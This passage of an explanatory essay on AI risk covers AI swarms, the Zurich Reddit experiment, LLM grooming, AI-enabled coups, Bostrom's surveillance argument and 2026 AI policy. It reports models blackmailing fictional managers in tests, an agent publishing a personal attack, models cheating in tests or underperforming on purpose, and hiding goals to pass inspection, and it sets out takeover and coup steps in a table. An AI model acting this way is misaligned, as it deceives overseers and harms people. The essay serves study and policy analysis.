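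One reply to such findings is that a successful covert operation leaves no trace in the data. OpenAI can catch operatives who use ChatGPT, but it can't see what they do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Detection has also become harder as cooperation has weakened. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center said that the American government had withdrawn its support for a network through which officials and companies shared information about threats to elections. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also reported weakening cooperation before the midterms.

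Counts of known operations do give only a minimum, but the hidden ones are not necessarily effective, since they face the same difficulty in finding an audience. An operation large enough to move a national vote by several points would also be hard to hide completely, because millions of people would have to see its messages, though they might not recognise them as part of an operation. Georgescu's sudden success was obvious on election night, but investigators were still arguing months later about what had caused it.

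### Can AI accounts fake public agreement?

People also judge a claim by how many others seem to believe it. An *AI swarm* is a group of coordinated AI-run accounts that pose as independent people. Its operators could use it to make a claim look widely believed without having to persuade anyone first.

Suppose you think a rumour has a 1% chance of being true, and that a stranger is twice as likely to repeat it if it is true as if it is false. Each independent stranger who repeats it should double the odds. After ten strangers, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. If one operator runs all ten accounts, they should count as one stranger at most, and the probability should rise only to about 2%. People don't calculate like this, but many do give weight to how many others repeat a claim, which is justified only to the extent that those others are independent.

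Older networks of fake accounts were often easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time. According to Schroeder and colleagues, accounts in a swarm could keep lasting identities, remember past conversations, and vary their language and timing while pursuing a shared aim. They could also test many versions of a message and spread whichever worked best. Operators could use the same accounts to harass a journalist or politician with what looked like spontaneous public anger. The paper's 22 authors include Nick Bostrom, David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, whose work criticises exaggerated claims about scheming AI.

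Much of this is a forecast. Fake accounts, fluent AI writing and groups of cooperating AI agents all exist, but Schroeder and colleagues don't document a swarm that combined them and changed public opinion. They call the harms conditional and expect some pressures that would limit them. People may move to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets, and platforms could lose money if users left because of the fakes. But fake accounts also make a platform look busier, which gives its owners a reason not to look hard for them.

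### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

The nearest thing to a field test of AI accounts ran from November 2024 to March 2025, when researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used them to post on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The AI accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, in some of which they claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

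For part of the experiment, another AI model guessed each person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, so that the reply could be tailored to them. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human ones, and that users had shown no sign of suspecting AI. Tailored comments did hardly any better than generic AI comments, which fits the laboratory evidence that personalisation adds little.

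The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments. Nobody had consented to take part, though the researchers' instructions to the model said the users had given informed consent. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment had ended, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. Members were angry that they had confided in, or argued with, invented victims. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university said its ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but that this advice was not binding. It gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, and the team decided not to publish.

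The researchers defended the deception by saying that the question was important and that people would have behaved differently if they had known. Critics replied that a legitimate question doesn't entitle anyone to manipulate people without their consent, and that earlier studies had tested AI persuasion with volunteers. The affair also illustrates how ethical concerns make manipulation hard to study in realistic settings, as Bengio and colleagues mention. People who run influence operations may be the most willing to run such tests without consent.

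Even taken at face value, the results are only weak evidence about what a swarm could do to an election, though they are good evidence that AI can pass unnoticed in a busy forum and win arguments there. People came to r/changemyview to have their views challenged, so they were probably easier to persuade than a typical voter. The experiment compared the AI accounts with ordinary commenters, many of whom may have put little effort into a reply. Although the AI accounts posed as people, they didn't coordinate to fake a majority.

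### False text planted for chatbots to repeat

A disinformation operation that can't attract readers can still reach people through chatbots. If it fills the web with copies of a false story, a chatbot may pick up the story in training or while searching for an answer, and repeat it to people who would never have visited the original site. Researchers call this *LLM grooming*, after large language models.

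A pro-Kremlin group of websites known as the Pravda network already seems to be publishing articles for programs that collect text for AI companies. Schroeder and colleagues point out that it copies articles across hundreds of web addresses, that its sites are awkward to use, and that few people visit them. The network's existence is well established, and its purpose is a reasonable inference from these features. The claim that such text will become fixed in future models and distort public debate is still a forecast.

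The false story's reach depends on how many people rely on chatbots. Bode and Groome cite a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. They also report that about 92% to 95% of AI answers about when, where and how to vote were accurate. If each of those adults had asked one such question, between 0.4% and 0.64% of all adults would have got a wrong answer, and most of the errors were probably ordinary mistakes.

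Exposure may be wider than that, because search engines now show AI summaries to people who never open a chatbot. In another survey, cited by Xinhua, about two in five voters had received election details this way. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has responded by launching a service that tracks language models' answers about candidates and suggests how to change them. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," said Eric Wilson, who runs a similar project on the right. The same methods would work for a false claim, though using them isn't necessarily deceptive.

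In the Brennan Center's tests, all six chatbots rejected well-known conspiracy theories about elections, which is mildly reassuring. Those theories are a fairly easy case, because journalists and officials have published many refutations. A chatbot is more likely to go wrong on an obscure rumour about a local candidate, because planted pages may be almost all it can find.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

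Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny something real, an advantage researchers call the *liar's dividend*. Politicians can benefit from it without making or distributing any fakes themselves. If one damaging video in a hundred is fake, a politician who says "that's AI" will sound desperate, but if half are fake, the excuse is as likely to be true as false, and supporters who want to believe it can do so without seeming foolish.

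In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd at one of her rallies. Thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own pictures (Atlantic Council, 2024). People who shared the claim pointed out that Harris's plane showed no reflection of the crowd, but the plane was angled away from it.

This case shows that politicians will try the excuse, but not that it works. It was especially unlikely to work here because thousands of people witnessed the rally. A secret recording of a conversation between two people would be much easier to deny. Checking with a chatbot may not help, because most of those the Brennan Center tested failed to recognise AI-made images, sometimes including their own.

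Before the midterms, experts quoted in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) worried that voters would start to doubt what was real as well as fall for fakes. In survey data that Bode and Groome describe, election officials also worried that AI-made content would undermine trust in the voting process itself. One person whom NPR quoted about the 2024 elections thought the information environment had become so polluted that "people just started to give up". That is an impression rather than a measurement, and trust in news and elections was already falling in many countries before these tools existed. Warnings about deepfakes could add to the problem, because people who expect fakes everywhere are easier to convince that a genuine recording is fake.

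## Can one scenario lead to another, and do their remedies conflict?

Mass manipulation could make both of the other scenarios more likely. A public that no longer knows which recordings to trust would find it hard to resist a leader who is dismantling the courts, or to agree on rules for AI companies. There are links in other directions too, though the evidence for them varies widely.

### How one scenario could feed another

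A misaligned AI could gain influence by persuading people. It might talk an engineer into giving it wider access, or convince a manager that a safety check is a waste of money. Chatbots have some of the ability this would take, since they have beaten champion debaters at changing opinions. Most of that effect faded within ten months, but a brief effect would be enough if the AI only needed someone to give it a password.

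There is less evidence that an AI would try. Models have blackmailed fictional managers in staged tests, and one agent operating outside a test published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. That agent was still trying to complete its assigned work. No documented case shows an AI building influence over people for a lasting purpose of its own.

The link from manipulation to political power needs little proof, because rulers have always used propaganda. How much AI adds probably depends on whether the ruler already controls the media. In a free election, an opponent with an equally persuasive campaign can cancel out the effect, but a ruler who can silence that opponent keeps all of it. AI propaganda may therefore be more useful for staying in office than for getting elected.

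Large amounts of AI-written text could also weaken a government without deceiving anyone. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues imagine an agency that invites comments on a proposed rule and checks every commenter's identity. Officials have long treated a careful, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cares about the issue. Once AI drafts everyone's letters, such a letter no longer shows this, even though none of the letters are fake. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that a society with weakened institutions would find it harder to coordinate against more advanced AI, a link to loss of control that is plausible but hard to test.

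### When obedience is the danger

Methods that make a model obey its developer also make it obey a developer who wants to seize power. The Forethought team thinks AI-enabled coups are a risk whether or not researchers learn to align AI. If they succeed, someone could align a system to one person. If they fail without noticing, a plotter might rely on an AI that only pretends to obey, and the coup could work at first, until the AI removed the plotter too. Probably only an obviously misaligned AI would deter a plotter.

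Training models to refuse illegal orders would help against coups, but people also fear that a misaligned AI would refuse its developer's orders. Developers can avoid part of this conflict by allowing a model to decline to help but never to resist being switched off or retrained. A soldier can likewise refuse to fire on a crowd without fighting the officers who come to relieve him. But a plotter who controls the training could retrain the model until it agrees, so someone else has to be able to block the retraining.

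The takeover story and the coup story share several steps, but they begin and end differently.

| Step | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the ambition | A goal the AI acquired in training | A person or small group |
| Computing power | The AI must steal it or avoid losing it | The plotters may already control it |
| Passing inspection | The AI hides its own goal | The AI hides its loyalty to the plotters |
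| Gaining force | Hacking, persuasion or a place in the army's systems | The same |
| Afterwards | People can't change the AI's goal | The ruler can change course, lose allies or die |

A human plotter can supply much of what an escaped AI would lack. METR judges that agents could not yet keep an operation running against a determined effort to shut it down, but the head of an AI company can order the staff to leave the computers on. The coup scenario also depends only on an ambitious person, not on a theory about what training does to a model's goals. But human plotters leave evidence that investigators know how to find, such as messages, payments and colleagues with doubts.

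### Restrict powerful models or share them?

Protecting military systems from hackers would help against both stories. Other remedies conflict, most clearly over who should have access to powerful models. Suppose each organisation with access to a dangerous model has a 1% chance of misusing it or losing it to thieves. With ten such organisations, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% (1 − 0.99^10). With 500, it is over 99%. But if only ten organisations have the model, nobody else has equally good tools to check on them or defend against them.

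Releasing an open-weight model has the opposite effect, but nobody can undo the release. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and inventions can't be uninvented. He imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Sooner or later, a few people would destroy cities.

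His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global problems that require states to cooperate.
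- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

Bostrom doubts that reducing the number of would-be destroyers would help much. He estimates that halving it might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a disaster would take. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to 100,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then matters only if the number needed lies between half the current number and the current number. The chance of that is log 2/log 100,000, or about 6%.

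He therefore considers preventing attacks through constant surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1% of world output. Building it would take years, while a black ball might leave only days to react, so waiting for clear evidence of danger could be fatal. He thinks threats from states would require much stronger global governance.

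Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question and gives no overall verdict on surveillance. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government.

According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Mistaken imprisonment is another problem. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a potential destroyer, there would be about 8,000 plotters worldwide, and jailing them at that ratio would also imprison 800,000 innocent people. Oppression on that scale might also create new enemies.

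The evidence for the harms is also better than the evidence for the benefits. Studies of China suggest that surveillance already helps a government suppress unrest, but nobody knows whether a black ball exists. Even if a surveillance state is better than ruined cities, those may not be the only choices. Bostrom himself suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. He also recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

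### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor worry more about people using AI for their own ends than about a superintelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they oppose *nonproliferation*, or limiting how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. They prefer *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into revealing passwords. A marketer's request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model as a thief's, so training the model to refuse either blocks honest users or fails to stop criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would build similar defences elsewhere, and they expect these to offer some protection against misaligned AI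 too.

They accept that the remedies conflict. Funding research, protecting whistleblowers and requiring companies to report incidents should help whatever AI turns out to be. Promoting competition and open models should help if AI is a normal technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these last two cautiously and being ready to change course.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that restrictions can delay the spread of a capability by only a few months. To delay it longer, governments would need to control open models and approve new releases, and each advance would bring demands for more control. The paper compares such restrictions with American limits on encryption software, which the government once treated as a weapons export. Officials and courts later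 rolled those limits back, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Critics doubt that AI is normal enough for this strategy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI similar to past technologies. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom the 2026 essay replies, argues that even developers don't know which dangerous abilities will emerge.

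Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on testing to catch a misaligned system early. They write that a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but that its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Yet some leading models are on the market even though they cheat in more than half of Gray Swan's test runs. Early tests would also miss a system that behaves well only while people can correct it.

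Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the patient cooperation between agencies that their plan requires. A delay of a few months may therefore be worthwhile if the people who need protection use it to prepare.

### Three tests from 2026

According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extraordinarily good at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit. It restricted the model to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. This addressed misuse directly. The programme could also make hacking harder in the takeover and coup stories, because defenders could repair flaws before attackers had equally good tools. However, one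 company decided whom to protect first and kept a powerful hacking tool for itself. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient.

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal website, pointed out that mandatory licensing would need authority from an act of Congress. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, Anthropic's public version. The Brennan Center (2026) described a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, and Anthropic withdrew both models for all users. They returned on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

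On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". By 8 July the government had approved a wider launch. The government reportedly finished its framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October.

Requiring government approval could stop a company from releasing a model that is dangerous because of misuse or misalignment, but it could also worsen power concentration, because a president could use it to reward friends and punish critics. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines one party's national committee secretly receiving the best models before an election while the other gets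 nothing. The government might also demand changes to what a model tells its users, which would make mass manipulation easier. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, raises a similar fear about concessions that restrict speech.

These warnings are about what the system would permit, and they don't show that anyone has used it this way. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials were retaliating against Anthropic, but the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the action was retaliation. On 3 August five senators asked what standards and legal powers the government was using, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. Publishing the criteria and allowing quick access to a court would make abuse harder while keeping most of the safety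 benefit.

The White House accord of 29 September relies on the companies instead. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord's four layers are internal controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary, though *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that it is meant to be "morally binding" and that legislation could follow.

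Internal controls are most useful against accidents and misaligned models, which executives also want to avoid. They are weaker against an executive who plans to misuse the company's AI and can overrule the people running the controls. The accord could make power concentration worse if politicians treat it as a reason not to pass laws. The independent audits matter most against power concentration, provided the auditors can examine what executives do with unreleased models.

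### Measures that help against more than one scenario

Independent assessors working inside an AI company could look for both misaligned models and abuse by the company's leaders. With them, the company also doesn't have to choose between keeping a model secret from outsiders and releasing it to everyone. There is good evidence that special access reveals things ordinary users can't see. Højmark and colleagues could study reward-seeking in o3 before its safety training only because they had versions saved partway through development. AISI could measure how well two OpenAI models hacked a network because it tested them with their safeguards switched off. Neither case shows that a company would stop a profitable project on an assessor's advice, so assessors also need the right to publish their findings.

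Audits for secret loyalties might also reveal a goal that nobody intended. For the 2025 Anthropic paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the one that could only chat with it failed. This is encouraging, but the objective was to exploit known flaws in reward models, not to serve a person, and the model's makers weren't trying to defeat the auditors. The Forethought team warns that a real plotter could order a loyal model to underperform in tests.

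Requiring automated accounts to identify themselves would make it harder to fake public agreement, whether the operator is a foreign government, a president or a misaligned AI. California has banned some deceptive uses of undisclosed bots in elections since 2019. Labels would help people see that a hundred apparent supporters might be run by one operator. They wouldn't stop AI from persuading people, since many voters moved towards a chatbot's candidate even when they knew it was a machine.

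There is little evidence that such rules work. The Reddit forum in the Zurich experiment required people to disclose AI-written comments, and the researchers broke the rule for four months without users noticing. Platforms could enforce disclosure by checking that each account belongs to a real person, but if the checks created a central register of names, a government could use it to find its critics. A system that confirms someone is human without recording who they are would avoid that risk, but it would keep bots out only if its designers could stop people from selling or lending their credentials.
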